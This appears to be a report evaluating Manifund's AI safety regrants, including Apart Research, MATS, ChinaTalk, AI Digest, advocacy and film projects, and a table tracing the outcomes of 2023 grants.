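Two of the three largest totals in Manifund's 2025 cycle went to organizations that were already well known in the field, although Manifund described regranting as especially good for "seeding new opportunities" in its 2026 appeal for donations.

Forethought received $365,000 in February 2026, more than half of it from Neel Nanda. Ethan Perez, who gave $100,000, wrote on Manifund that Forethought's work had been one of the biggest influences on his own research and had led him into several new areas. His comment is a strong reason to think the work is good, but it also suggests that Forethought didn't need regrantors to discover it. Alexandra Bates, who gave $50,000, came closest to explaining why it needed their money, but she said only that it seemed "at least somewhat funding constrained".

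The case for Lightcone Infrastructure, which received $135,000 from four regrantors between June 2025 and January 2026, is more like the case for SaferAI. Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone $4.5 million in 2022 and $3 million in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, a page that also lists other grants. But Mangla and Thomas Larsen both wrote that Lightcone now had trouble getting money from the usual sources. If they are right, the regrants helped replace lost support. That doesn't seed anything new, but it is a better use of regrants than adding money to an organization that foundations are still keen to fund.

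In his call for applications, Hobbhahn, by then a regrantor himself, offered $1,000 to $20,000 for small independent projects. He then gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what he had left, and admitted that it wasn't the sort of thing he had meant to fund. Together, Forethought and Lightcone received $500,000, a quarter of the money in the cycle and enough for about 77 regrants of the median size.

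## Training programs and fellowships

When a regrantor funds a training program, the program's organizers choose whom to admit and what to teach. The results depend on both choices, so even when they look impressive, it is hard to tell how much the teaching contributed.

### What a program can show

Programs usually report how many people they trained, what those people published, and what jobs they took in AI safety. The number trained is the least informative, because it can include people who attended for one weekend. Publications are more informative, since anyone can read them. Jobs are closest to what most donors are paying for, but they are weak evidence of a program's effect because, as with individual grantees, the people selected might have found those jobs anyway.

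Selection matters most at programs that reject nearly all applicants. In 2024 Kidd wrote that MATS had 1,220 applicants for its summer program and expected to accept 3% to 5% of them, a rate he compared to MIT's. Those accepted would probably do well even if MATS taught them nothing. Anthropic reports that over 65% of the 200 or more fellows in its program have published work from their fellowship. This is good evidence that the program produces research, but it doesn't show what the fellows would have done elsewhere.

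A program could estimate its effect on careers by comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, since the two groups should be very similar. If 60% of those admitted and 50% of those rejected work in AI safety two years later, the program can claim credit for about ten percentage points. Some of the rejected applicants will have joined another program, so the comparison shows how much better this one is than the next best option, which is also what a donor choosing between programs needs to know. However, the groups would often be too small for a firm answer.

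A donor asked Apart Research how it knew that a participant who got a research post at Oxford wouldn't have found something as good without Apart. Apart replied on Manifund that its fellows had spent most of their job interviews discussing their Apart projects, which suggests that the projects help. It acknowledged that evidence the fellows couldn't have produced similar work alone was "harder to come by", and it relied on the fellows' own opinions. Apart's later claims have much the same weakness.

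### Apart Research and its 2025 appeal

Apart has run hackathons since November 2022. Participants spend a weekend on a small AI safety project and submit a report. Those whose reports are promising can spend four to six weeks in the Studio, a stage for turning the idea into a research proposal. Some then join a remote fellowship, which lasts several months and aims to produce a published paper. Apart expects most people to leave along the way, which lets it concentrate on those who have already produced something good.

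In its proposal for the first half of 2024, Apart Research reported 17 hackathons with more than 1,000 participants in 2023. Ten of its 24 fellows had finished their research. Apart asked for $164,000 to keep operating for six months and another $84,000 to grow. Kidd gave $5,000.

Apart's 2025 appeal was much more urgent because the organization's funding would end in June (Apart Research, 2025). It had raised about $680,000 in twelve months from SFF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy. According to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*, Open Philanthropy had given it $161,280 that January for monthly hackathons. Apart wanted $954,800 to run for a year with eight full-time staff, and warned that without enough money it would have to disband the team.

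A former participant asked in a public post, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, how an established organization had got into this position. Apart replied that the Long-Term Future Fund had unexpectedly turned it down. It said it had exceeded the goals of its last grant from the fund and felt confident of another, but hadn't realized how short of money the fund was. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart hoped, and funders had been slow to reply. Apart added that it was confident the team would pull through, which sounds much less desperate than its appeal for funding.

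Apart Research set four funding targets. With $120,000 it could survive, but would have to cut staff and all its programs. It needed at least $238,700 to continue its research and events for three months, $477,400 to reach the end of the year, and the full sum to continue into 2026.

Most of the first people to respond had taken part in Apart's programs. Early on, the page showed $346 in pledges and several grateful comments. Regrantors gave larger sums. Kidd gave $10,000, Gavin Leech gave $5,000, and Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave $100,000. Ngo wrote on Manifund that a culture of hands-on experimentation was probably the best form of AI safety outreach, and that Apart had built one very well. His regrant to Apart was five-sixths of everything he gave in the 2025 cycle.

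The page's total of $135,000 was only just above the lowest target, but Apart kept all three of its programs. In November 2025 Apart Research published new figures in another request for donations:

| | In the 2025 appeal | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 8 (budgeted) | about 4 |
| Hackathons to date | 42 | 45 |
| Hackathon participants | over 3,500 | over 5,000 |
| Fellows | 105 | 105 |
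| Peer-reviewed papers | 22 | 22 |
| Placements | 26 | 30 |

Some of the November totals are probably out of date. Apart also reported five hackathons since June, which should have brought the total to about 47. It listed one new paper at the main NeurIPS conference and four at its workshops, so the paper total must have risen unless Apart counts papers differently. The unchanged figures therefore don't show that the fellowship had stopped.

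Apart had hoped to publish 10 to 15 papers in a year on its full budget. Publishing five in about five months with half the staff would put it on schedule if workshop papers count, though workshops are usually easier to get into. Apart also said it was working at capacity and couldn't support all its qualified applicants without more money.

The appeal probably kept Apart going, at about half the size it had planned. Its budget allowed $691,200 a year for eight staff, or $86,400 each. At that rate, the $115,000 in regrants would pay four people for about four months, most of the time between the June deadline and the November report. Apart also took donations through its website and had sponsors for some events, but regrants were much more important to it than to Apollo or Epoch.

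Apart changed its leadership during the same period. Its co-founder Esben Kran was building Seldon, a for-profit sister organization and presumably the one whose startup program Luthien later joined. Apart told Austin Chen on Manifund that Kran had become chairman and would serve as chief executive until the board found a replacement. Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, a former research engineer at Apart, is now chief executive, according to Foresight Institute's page *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*. The same page lists a new version of the fellowship, with six to eight weeks of full-time, in-person work.

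Apart Research has continued to run large hackathons. In *AI Manipulation Hackathon*, it advertised an event for more than 500 people in early 2026. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026), in *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, expected over 100 teams at another in April. Later that year Apart worked with local groups on a hackathon across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues (2026), in *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*, say it was meant to build research communities outside the field's usual centers.

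### What Apart's participants went on to do

Apart's best-known paper introduced DarkBench, which tests whether chatbots use "dark patterns", design tricks that manipulate users. The machine-learning conference ICLR selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025, as it did for 1.8% of accepted papers, according to Apart. Apart also says the paper led the EU's AI Office to ask Kran for technical help with testing for manipulation. The paper was a reason for Ngo's confidence in Apart, but his regrants didn't fund it because it was finished before he made them.

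The 30 placements are harder to assess. They equal 29% of the fellows but less than 1% of the hackathon participants, and neither percentage is an exact placement rate because Apart also counts people whose jobs it credits mainly to a hackathon. One of the people placed is Sami Jawhar, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics who joined METR. He could surely have found a good job without Apart, but he might not have found one in AI safety. Apart says its hackathons are meant to bring experienced people into the field.

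Other former participants have started organizations. Cameron Tice, who said that his life changed when he applied for an Apart hackathon, founded Geodesic Research, which studies the safety of AI systems' written reasoning. Luke Marks, now a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that Apart had moved his career forward by 1.5 to 2 years. He can only guess how his career would have gone without Apart, and Apart chose which testimonials to publish.

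Several programs can also take credit for the same person. Apart's list of successes includes participants who went on to MATS and to ARENA, a technical course for safety engineers. If one of these participants later joins METR, both Apart and the later program can report a placement, and a donor who added up their figures would count that person twice.

Apart could make a fair comparison between the people it admitted to the Studio and those who narrowly missed it by checking how many in each group published a paper or found a job in the field. Participants had submitted 485 hackathon reports by November 2025, and Apart had admitted 45 people to the Studio since it opened in late 2024. The comparison would test the later stages but not the hackathons, which let in almost anyone.

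Most of the evidence on the hackathons comes from surveys. Gelves (2026), in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, reported that 14 of the hub's 16 survey respondents were now trying to move into AI safety. Gelves, who organized the hub, advised readers to treat this result with caution. Many respondents may have wanted to move before they came, and a good number will probably change their minds.

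### Kidd's smaller training regrants

Kidd made several other training regrants in 2024 and early 2025. The largest was $39,000 in 2024 for an AI safety textbook, which let one of its authors work on it full-time for six months. Kidd hoped this would produce enough of the book to attract a long-term funder. The book seems to have become the AI Safety Atlas, which Kidd was recommending to other donors by spring 2025.

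Kidd gave $15,000 to Catalyze Impact around the beginning of 2024. Catalyze wanted to help people start AI safety organizations by finding them co-founders and teaching them how to run one. Kidd, an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, calculated that the money would last three months, long enough to hear from a larger funder. He still described himself as an adviser near the end of the year, so Catalyze apparently continued beyond those three months.

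PIBBSS, which helps academics from other fields apply their expertise to AI safety, received $25,000 from Kidd in 2024 and the same amount from Leech in December 2025. Kidd admired several of its alumni, including Adam Shai, who applied a theory called computational mechanics to interpretability, and Gabriel Weil, who studies how tort law could make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Both had done the work he admired before he donated. Kidd gave only the minimum the project needed, and called his donation "not very counterfactual" because PIBBSS already had a large budget and a good record.

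Kidd also worried that PIBBSS was giving up its unusual research for more conventional interpretability. He thought this would make PIBBSS easier to fund but less useful, since other programs already did that work. Both regrants paid for its programs in general, so no particular group of fellows can be attributed to them. PIBBSS was still receiving donations more than a year after Kidd's regrant.

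Two regrants went to projects run by Yanni Kyriacos in Australia. Kidd had started his career there and still advised Kyriacos's organization, AI Safety ANZ. In late 2024 Kidd gave $14,901 for a weekend version of ARENA, for people who couldn't leave their jobs for a month to take the course in Britain. His estimate of $459 to $596 per participant implies about 25 places. Kyriacos still had to find a teaching assistant, which Kidd considered important to the course's success.

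In early 2025 Kidd gave Kyriacos another $5,167 to cover two months' rent for the Sydney AI Safety Hub. Kidd argued that shared offices had helped groups such as METR and Apollo get started, and that $30,000 for a full year would be a bargain. He acknowledged that Sydney might not have enough researchers to fill the space, and that the office would soon need a larger funder. By April, Kyriacos had an appeal on Manifund titled "Help Keep AI Safety ANZ Alive", so the organization behind the office was also short of money. It is unclear whether the office found a permanent funder.

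MATS also raised money on Manifund. The payments on Kidd's account show $190,178 in donations by about the start of 2024, including one of $150,000. They don't name the donors, so the full amount can't be counted as regrants. Kidd said the money allowed MATS to admit another 8.5 scholars that winter, at $22,400 each. This figure is more useful than total enrollment because it counts only the places the donations added. MATS was still running in June 2026, when Kidd's Manifund profile listed him as its chief executive.

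### The Asterisk fellowship and the Groundless residency

The Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship received $70,000 in June 2025, with $60,000 from Neel Nanda and $10,000 from Chen. Chen thought that getting more people to blog about transformative AI was "a straightforwardly good idea". Nanda believed that existing funders had overlooked the fellowship rather than rejected it.

A blogging fellowship is better judged by whether its fellows kept writing after it ended and whether anyone outside AI safety read them than by whether they found jobs. Manifund's dashboard lists the payments but not the fellows or their posts, so it doesn't show whether either happened. Nanda had said he was open to giving more, but the dashboard shows no further regrant to the fellowship over the following year. This is only weak evidence that the fellowship didn't run again, since another funder could have paid for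 a second round.

Even less is public about the Groundless Alignment Residency, which received $15,000 from Ngo in October 2025. The dashboard doesn't list the participants or what they produced, and it shows no second payment by the end of June 2026. Ngo's only later regrant in that cycle was $5,000 for another training project, the Ambitious AI Alignment Seminar.

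## Journalism, advocacy and public communication

The Asterisk fellowship trained people to write about AI. Other regrants paid for the writing itself, or for films, demonstrations and campaigns meant to change what people think about AI or what governments do about it. A project like this can publish its work, reach an audience, and change some of that audience's beliefs or decisions. The size of the audience doesn't always indicate the effect, since many readers of an article may already agree with it, and a memo with only four readers can change a law.

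For most of these regrants, public records are enough to confirm that the work was published and sometimes to estimate its audience roughly. Audience figures exist for most online work, but they usually come from the publisher and measure very different things. A newsletter subscriber has asked for every issue, while a social media "impression" only means that a post appeared on someone's screen. Influence is the hardest to document, because an official who reads a newsletter before a meeting rarely says so in public. There is little public evidence of it except anecdotes, most of them from the grantees.

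In the 2025 cycle, regrantors gave roughly $290,000 to journalism, advocacy and public communication about AI, about a seventh of the total, based on a count of the grants on Manifund's dashboard. About two-thirds went to one film and one website. The best-documented case is older and cost much less.

### ChinaTalk

Jordan Schneider started ChinaTalk as a graduate student in Beijing. By mid-2023 it was a newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US-China relations, with 26,000 subscribers and a budget of $35,000 a year. ChinaTalk's Manifund proposal, *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI*, says that Schneider and his head of operations worked part-time and that two editors each worked about five hours a week. Guest writers earned about $100 an article. Subscriptions and a few advertisements funded ChinaTalk, and Schneider supported himself by consulting for companies.

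He asked for $150,000 so he could stop consulting and hire a fellow for $85,000 to write about AI safety in China. As far as he knew, nobody else was writing about it full-time in English.

Joel Becker, a longtime listener, couldn't understand why nobody had funded ChinaTalk already. He worried that people who knew more about China than he did had found something wrong with Schneider's work. A call with Schneider convinced him that funders had stayed away for other reasons:

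- Foundations were afraid of anything to do with China, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge it and partly because of the politics. Some advertisers felt the same.
- Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their donations and fund much of AI safety, avoided anything that might encourage an AI race.
- The grant was too small for a large foundation to bother with. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was enthusiastic about ChinaTalk but too busy to consider grants of that size.
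- Schneider had only just begun to look for donations, having hoped to live on subscriptions.

If Becker was right, these reasons had little to do with the quality of the work. He also asked two people he trusted, including a China expert who had once been mildly skeptical of Schneider's technical knowledge, and both were in favor. He concluded that ChinaTalk was perhaps the best opportunity on Manifund so far.

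Becker had also asked Schneider which policies or careers ChinaTalk might have changed. Schneider wasn't comfortable answering many of his questions in public, so they talked privately, and Becker was impressed by a confidential list of US officials Schneider had briefed. The best evidence of ChinaTalk's influence was therefore available only to the regrantor.

Becker gave $10,000 and later another $5,000, although by then he had become somewhat less optimistic. Schneider's Manifund account also shows $20,000 from about a year later, presumably from Evan Hubinger, and four small gifts, for a total of $37,567. Richardson credits Becker and Hubinger with $37,000, and Manifund credits them with $38,000, so either they made the small gifts too or Manifund counted other people's money as theirs. Either way, Schneider got about a quarter of what he had asked for and less than half of the fellow's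 salary.

ChinaTalk has grown a great deal since then:

| | Mid-2023 | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 26,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 |
| Staff | Four people, all part-time | First two full-time employees hired | Five people |
| Outside funders it named | None | Emergent Ventures, Schmidt Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Hubinger | Coefficient Giving, Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Anthropic and three others |

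The regrants were ChinaTalk's first outside funding. Larger funders followed, including Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors ChinaTalk covers. ChinaTalk doesn't say how much each funder gave. Irene Zhang, one of its two part-time editors in 2023, is still on the team.

Whether the regrants made ChinaTalk grow faster is less clear. Schneider wrote in the proposal that the audience had grown by 140% in the previous year, before any donor was involved. ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review* reports 60% growth in 2025, to 65,000 subscribers, which implies about 41,000 at the start of that year. ChinaTalk therefore gained about 15,000 subscribers in the year and a half after the proposal and about 24,000 in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek made ChinaTalk's subject front-page news.

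#### The DeepSeek translation

Manifund's favorite example of ChinaTalk's work is its early coverage of DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an annotated English translation of a Chinese business publication's July 2024 interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who was little known abroad. Its introduction called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch". The piece explained that DeepSeek had redesigned its models to run so cheaply that it set off a price war in China. Liang told the interviewer that bans on shipments of advanced chips were a problem for the company, but that money never had been. This would have interested people working on US export controls.

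ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) discussed the translation on 31 December 2024, so ChinaTalk's readers had it at least 20 days before DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Nine days after the release, Fortune (2025) wrote that Liang had kept a low profile until he "burst onto the global stage", and reported that DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's US App Store. The interview had already been public in Chinese for months, so ChinaTalk's contribution was to notice that it mattered and translate it into English.

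Richardson, who used to trade on prediction markets, wrote that ChinaTalk's foresight might have made him a lot of money, and that he should perhaps pay it more attention. Evidently he hadn't profited from it. The work was good and timely, but it didn't change what Richardson did, even though he was one of its warmest admirers.

The last large regrant arrived only a few months before the translation and may have helped pay for it. But ChinaTalk had other donors by early 2025 and accepts only unrestricted money, so no donation can be tied to a particular article.

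#### Who reads it, and what they do about it

ChinaTalk's audience is large for its field. Each podcast episode gets 10,000 to 15,000 listens, which may not include people who hear it through Lawfare, a national security website that also distributes the show. ChinaTalk says the next-largest Substack newsletter from a think tank has 35,000 subscribers, but that older institutions such as Brookings have about 200,000 people on their email lists.

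In early 2025 ChinaTalk reported praise from senior White House officials, senators and cabinet secretaries. It now tells potential advertisers that its readers "quite literally write the policies" governing US relations with China, and that it has more than 200 active subscribers at the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*. These claims about its audience are plausible, but none includes an example of a decision that ChinaTalk changed.

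ChinaTalk has also moved away from the subject Schneider first asked donors to support. ChinaTalk's *The 20 Most Interesting Ideas We've Found in 2026* (2026) includes an estimate that China has about one-eighth of the world's AI computing power, and an argument that DeepSeek's status as a national champion is holding it back. Other entries are about drug development, Chinese military purges and Egypt's new capital city, and few concern AI safety. This work serves donors who wanted policymakers to understand Chinese AI, but offers much less to those who mainly wanted coverage of the Chinese debate about AI safety.

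Regrantors have since supported journalism less directly. In June 2026, three of them gave a total of about $28,000 to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. A Tarbell grant supported ChinaTalk's article on AI in Chinese schools, so a regrant to the center can pay for work at an outlet that regrantors already know. These regrants are too recent to judge.

### AI Digest and the AI Village

AI Digest is a website that explains what AI systems can do through interactive demonstrations. It belongs to the charity Sage, which launched it in October 2023. Open Philanthropy gave it $550,000 before any regrantor funded it. It received $97,000 in regrants between June and December 2025, including $72,000 from Becker. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village* estimates that running the site at the same size for a year would cost $800,000, so the regrants covered about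 six weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo and Erik Jenner together gave another $125,000 outside Manifund.

AI Digest hopes to improve the decisions of governments and AI companies, mostly by informing the educated public and people who work on policy. It gives its work away online and can't easily tell what effect it has, so it planned to collect "importance-weighted anecdotes", reasoning that one important use can matter more than thousands of page views. In its hypothetical example, a White House aide uses one of its charts in a conversation that shifts a top official's view of AI progress. AI Digest expected to miss most cases like that because they would be brief and private.

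This gives the team less reason to chase clicks, which is sensible given the site's goals. But AI Digest hears only the stories people tell it, and it decides for itself which are important. It would be hard to say what result would count as failure. The team said it was uncertain about the method and asked for feedback.

By June 2025, AI Digest had some good anecdotal evidence of its reach. The UK civil service was using two of its pages in training materials on advanced AI, and congressional staff had seen a video of one of its projects at a panel in Washington. The civil service example is more convincing because an institution with no stake in AI Digest chose to teach from its work. The audience figures were mixed. The mailing list had about 15,000 people, and posts on Twitter had made 1.6 million impressions in a year, but the account had only about 3,800 followers. The regrants could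 not yet have affected any of these results.

Most of Becker's money was for the AI Village, a live AI Digest project. Several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) share an environment and work toward a goal while the public watches. Most tests of AI systems use self-contained tasks that a computer can score, whereas the village shows what agents do with open-ended projects, including how they work together and where they get stuck.

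Austin Chen worried that other funders could easily have paid for AI Digest. Becker replied that those funders undervalued it because they saw the village as communication, and that it should be "a science play". He found it remarkable that AI systems in 2025 scored near the top on most difficult technical benchmarks yet couldn't carry out basic experiments. Jenner thought the village could also show differences in personality between models, since it gives them the same goal in the same setting.

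Becker acknowledged that the village wasn't doing very good science yet. He couldn't tell how far the agents' failures came from the way AI Digest had set them up, and the number of independent trials was tiny. Findings like these also go out of date quickly, because each new generation of models may succeed where the last one failed. If he is right about what the village is for, his regrants should be judged by whether researchers have learned something from it that they couldn't learn from a benchmark, rather than by viewing figures.

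Becker disclosed that he was friends with two of Sage's founders. Thomas Larsen, who gave $10,000, wrote that he had no conflicts of interest, although Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, his co-authors on *AI 2027*, were advisers to AI Digest.

### The AI 2027 team

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of how AI systems could automate AI research and soon far surpass human abilities. It quickly became one of the most widely discussed pieces of writing about AI risk. In May, Chen, Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd gave its authors $5,000 each for "AI forecasting and policy research by the AI 2027 team".

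*AI 2027* is a famous work by Manifund grantees, but the regrants did not contribute to it. The project's name shows that the scenario already existed when the grants were made, and its success was probably the reason for them. The regrants supported only the team's later work, which the dashboard doesn't identify.

A grant that follows a success can still be a good idea, because it rewards people for work they did without knowing whether anyone would pay for it. The authors were also clearly able to reach a large audience. But the grant isn't an example of a regrantor spotting talent early, as Becker did with ChinaTalk.

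### A feature film, a documentary, a TikTok channel and a musical

The largest communication grant of the 2025 cycle was $100,000 for *Development of a Cautionary Tale Feature Film about Gradual Disempowerment*, a film project about humans slowly losing influence to AI. Gavin Leech gave $97,000 in August 2025 and Chen gave the rest. Leech wrote on Manifund that the filmmaker, Petr, and his team were making some of the only AI art he admired. He also backed up their claim that using AI made their films more than ten times cheaper than conventional ones. Chen was encouraged by Petr's earlier work with Dwarkesh Patel, host of a popular podcast about AI.

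If the claim about costs is right, $100,000 would buy what a conventional production gets for over $1 million, which is still a small budget for a feature film. The planned twelve months of work would have ended around August 2026. "Development" can also mean the stage before filming, when a team writes the script and looks for money, so it may be wrong to expect a finished film from this grant.

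Regrantors gave much smaller amounts to three other projects:

| Project | Regrants | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Making God*, a documentary about the risks of AI | $10,000 from Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch | April and May 2025 |
| A TikTok channel about AI safety | About $11,000 from Nanda, Chen and Kidd | August and September 2025 |
| *Out of This Box*, a musical about AI safety | About $10,000 from Kidd and Chen | April 2025 |

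Manifund's dashboard has no release dates, performances or viewing figures for these three projects or the feature film, so it doesn't show whether they achieved even the first of the three results, reaching the public.

The TikTok channel's target was in the title of its project page, "Grow An AI Safety Tiktok Channel To Reach Ten Million People". Doing that on the regrants alone would cost about $1.10 per thousand people, which would be remarkably cheap. But a person "reached" on TikTok may have watched for two seconds and remembered nothing. It would be more useful to know how many people watched to the end or came back for another video.

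A musical gets its audience's attention for an evening, but that audience is small, and people who buy tickets to a show about AI safety may already be worried about AI. The documentary and the feature film could combine a large audience with a long running time if they find distributors. That is a good argument for funding films in general, but the results depend on distribution, which comes after the regrantor's money has run out.

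Some of the program's video funding went to subjects other than AI. Abramovitch gave about $5,000 to *Making God*, but $20,000 to a YouTube channel on progress studies (the study of what causes economic and technological progress) and about $8,000 for videos on free speech in Britain.

### Campaigns for a treaty and for a pause

Regrantors have spent very little on advocacy. In October 2025, Kidd gave $10,000 to Rufo Guerreschi for "The Deal of the Century", a campaign to persuade enough of the people who influence President Trump's AI policy to support a global AI treaty led by the United States and China. The campaign raised $11,050 in all, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant KpuVTyG2f8*.

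Whether the two governments sign a treaty is a poor measure of this campaign. Success was always unlikely on $11,050, and many better-funded people would have a stronger claim to any treaty. But the campaign is easier to assess than one aimed at the public, because it targeted a short list of people. Guerreschi could record what each of them had said about a treaty beforehand, whether he got a meeting, and what they said later. If none of them replied, that would be fairly clear evidence that he hadn't influenced them, though a changed position wouldn't prove that he had caused it.

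Kidd also gave $5,000 in February 2026 to Evitable, listed on Manifund as "a new public-facing AI risk non-profit". The dashboard doesn't record what Evitable did with the money.

No regrant for a campaign to pause AI development is confirmed, though one organizer asked for money in the program's first weeks. Holly Elmore had left a job at Rethink Priorities because she thought people in AI safety were biased against political advocacy (Elmore, 2023). In her proposal, she said she wanted to organize a popular movement for a moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence, and might found an organization within six months. She soon began to worry that this was too political for Manifund. US law allows charities like Manifund to do only a limited amount of lobbying. Manifund was still working out how much of the project it could fund when she set up a separate appeal on GoFundMe.

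The plan led Elmore to found PauseAI US. By late 2024 the organization had only enough money to last until the end of the year and was raising more through a project on Manifund's site, though not necessarily from regrantors. The dashboard lists no grants in the 2025 cycle to PauseAI US or any other project whose stated goal is a pause.

PauseAI US (2024) campaigns for an international treaty to pause the most advanced AI development, but it expects most of its benefit to come from shifting the range of ideas people take seriously, so that more moderate safety measures seem reasonable. If that works, more moderate advocates will achieve the visible successes. A donor could check whether support for a pause has grown, but would find it almost impossible to tell how much of the change was due to one small group.

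Researchers could answer part of this question with an experiment. They could show a campaign message to one randomly chosen group and something unrelated to another, then compare how many people in each sign a petition or contact a politician. If 6% of the first group and 4% of the second did so, the message would have prompted about two more people in a hundred to act. The experiment would show which messages are worth spreading before anyone pays for a film or a TikTok channel, though it wouldn't measure the effect of a whole campaign.

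*How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025) sought at least $25,000 on Manifund to test messages experimentally. Nadel argued that most people already tell pollsters they are worried about AI and support stronger regulation, but that the AI safety movement has failed to turn this into action. In December 2025, with fifteen days left to raise money, the proposal had raised nothing, and as of July 2026 the dashboard showed no regrant to it.

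## Stalled and unreported projects among the 2023 grants

Finding out how often regrants fail would require tracing the outcome of every grant from one period, including the obscure ones. The grants from July to December 2023 suit this best because those grantees have had nearly three years to produce something.

### When a project has stalled

A project counts as stalled if it ended, or its grantee stopped reporting, without producing the planned output or naming a successor. It is easy to confirm that a grantee stopped reporting, but the project may still have produced an output that was never mentioned on Manifund.

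Three kinds of project are easy to mistake for stalled ones:

- **Planned end.** Robert Long's grant paid for five weeks of research. A page that goes quiet after a short project may only mean that the project is over.
- **Change of direction.** Joseph Bloom switched from grid-world models to sparse autoencoders with his funders' agreement.
- **Silence while work goes on.** The WMDP benchmark is widely used, although its project page has no update.

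Late reports are also common. Long posted his update more than a year after his grant, and Apollo Research took about two years to close its page. Six months without an update is therefore weak evidence that a project has stalled.

A later grant is a borderline case under this definition. In 2024 Adam Gleave gave $38,952 to Alex Lintz, who had taken a career risk to start an organization that, in Gleave's words, "didn't pan out". The grant partly paid for work Lintz had already done. Gleave doesn't usually fund work retroactively, but he made an exception because Lintz had had good reason to expect money from elsewhere, and it had fallen through for reasons outside Lintz's control.

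Gleave made the regrant after the organization had failed, and he knew about the failure. He wanted Lintz to have another try at something, so the organization's failure doesn't mean the regrant stalled. A regrant should be judged by what the money was for, not by everything the grantee attempted. Likewise, a grantee's later success doesn't mean that an abandoned project was completed.

### The grants that can be identified

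In its review of 2023, Manifund counted 27 technical AI safety projects, which received $1.57 million, and 10 AI governance projects, which received $112,000. Some projects may be in both groups, and the totals include gifts from ordinary donors. The review describes only a few of the grants.

Manifund's announcements and the payment records of individual regrantors identify 22 recipients of AI safety regrants, who together received about $1.28 million. They account for roughly three-quarters of the money in Manifund's two categories, but perhaps only 60% of the projects.

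The list is more complete for some regrantors than for others. Ryan Kidd's first five payments total exactly $50,000, his whole budget, according to Manifund's record of his account. Gleave's account shows that two grants were made from his first budget of $400,000 and that exactly the remainder was then returned. Manifund credits Evan Hubinger with nine grants in 2023, but only six are listed here.

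The records give only the approximate age of each payment, so some payments below may date from early 2024. This section leaves out the WMDP grant because Manifund dates it to January 2024. It also leaves out two December 2023 entries from Longterm Wiki, which doesn't separate regrants from other donations. These are $20,000 for Athena, a program for women in alignment research, and $25,000 for work in universities on AI policy careers.

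A dash in the table means that the announcements and payment records don't have enough information to fill in that entry. The grantee may still have posted a final report or published good work, so a dash doesn't imply that the project failed.

| Grantee or project | From regrantors | Results posted on Manifund | Output | Follow-on funding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mentored by Ethan Perez | $400,000 | — | — | — | Unresolved |
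| Apollo Research | $325,000 | Yes | Model evaluations and research | Yes | Carried on |
| MATS | $150,000 | Yes | Extra places for scholars | — | Completed |
| Timaeus | $143,200 | Final report | Two papers | Yes | Mostly completed |
| Damiano Fornasiere and Pietro Greiner | $60,000 | Progress update | Literature review and draft definitions | $10,000 from another regrantor | Unresolved |
| Lawrence Chan | $30,000 | Yes | Two papers | — | Changed direction |
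| Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple | $30,000 | — | — | — | Unresolved |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | Yes | Two posts, then SAELens | Yes | Changed direction |
| Can Rager | $25,000 | — | — | — | Unresolved |
| ChinaTalk | $17,550 | — | Newsletter and podcast | Yes | Carried on |
| Catalyze Impact | $15,000 | — | — | — | Carried on |
| Guide to singular learning theory | $10,530 | — | — | — | Unresolved |
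| Apart Research, two projects | $10,000 | — | Hackathons and papers | Yes | Carried on |
| Good Ancestors | $10,000 | — | — | Yes | Carried on |
| Robert Long | $7,200 | Yes | Paper with Perez | Yes | Completed |
| Cadenza Labs | $5,000 | — | — | — | Unresolved |
| Policy work at IAPS | $5,000 | — | — | — | Unresolved |
| Holly Elmore | $5,000 | — | PauseAI US | Yes | Carried on |
| Study of a Chinese cybersecurity agency | $3,000 | — | — | — | Unresolved |
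| Survey of neuroscience for interpretability | $2,950 | — | — | — | Unresolved |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | Yes | Research platform | Yes | Changed direction |
| Office space in Serbia | $1,100 | — | — | — | Unresolved |

MATS received about $190,000 in total that year. The table counts only the $150,000 that Manifund's review attributes to Tristan Hume, because the review gives no amount for the other regrantor, Hubinger. The ChinaTalk figure covers only money from Joel Becker. Manifund's record of his payments shows three smaller gifts to ChinaTalk, worth $2,550 in all, besides the two large ones.

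### Why the failure rate stays open

| Status | Recipients | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed or carried on | 9 | $682,950 | 53% |
| Changed direction | 3 | $57,500 | 4% |
| Confirmed as stalled | 0 | $0 | 0% |
| Unresolved | 10 | $542,580 | 42% |

Of the 22 projects, twelve succeeded and ten are unresolved. If all ten failed, the success rate is 55% by number of projects and 58% by funding. Leaving them out raises both figures to 100%, which is useless as an estimate. The twelve are easy to trace because they became well known, found other funders or kept reporting, and the ten could have done much worse.

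Even 55% is a generous estimate of success, because "carried on" means only that the organization survived or the grantee continued the same work under another name. Catalyze Impact, for example, was apparently still operating a year after its grant, but that doesn't show whether its pilot program for new founders went well.

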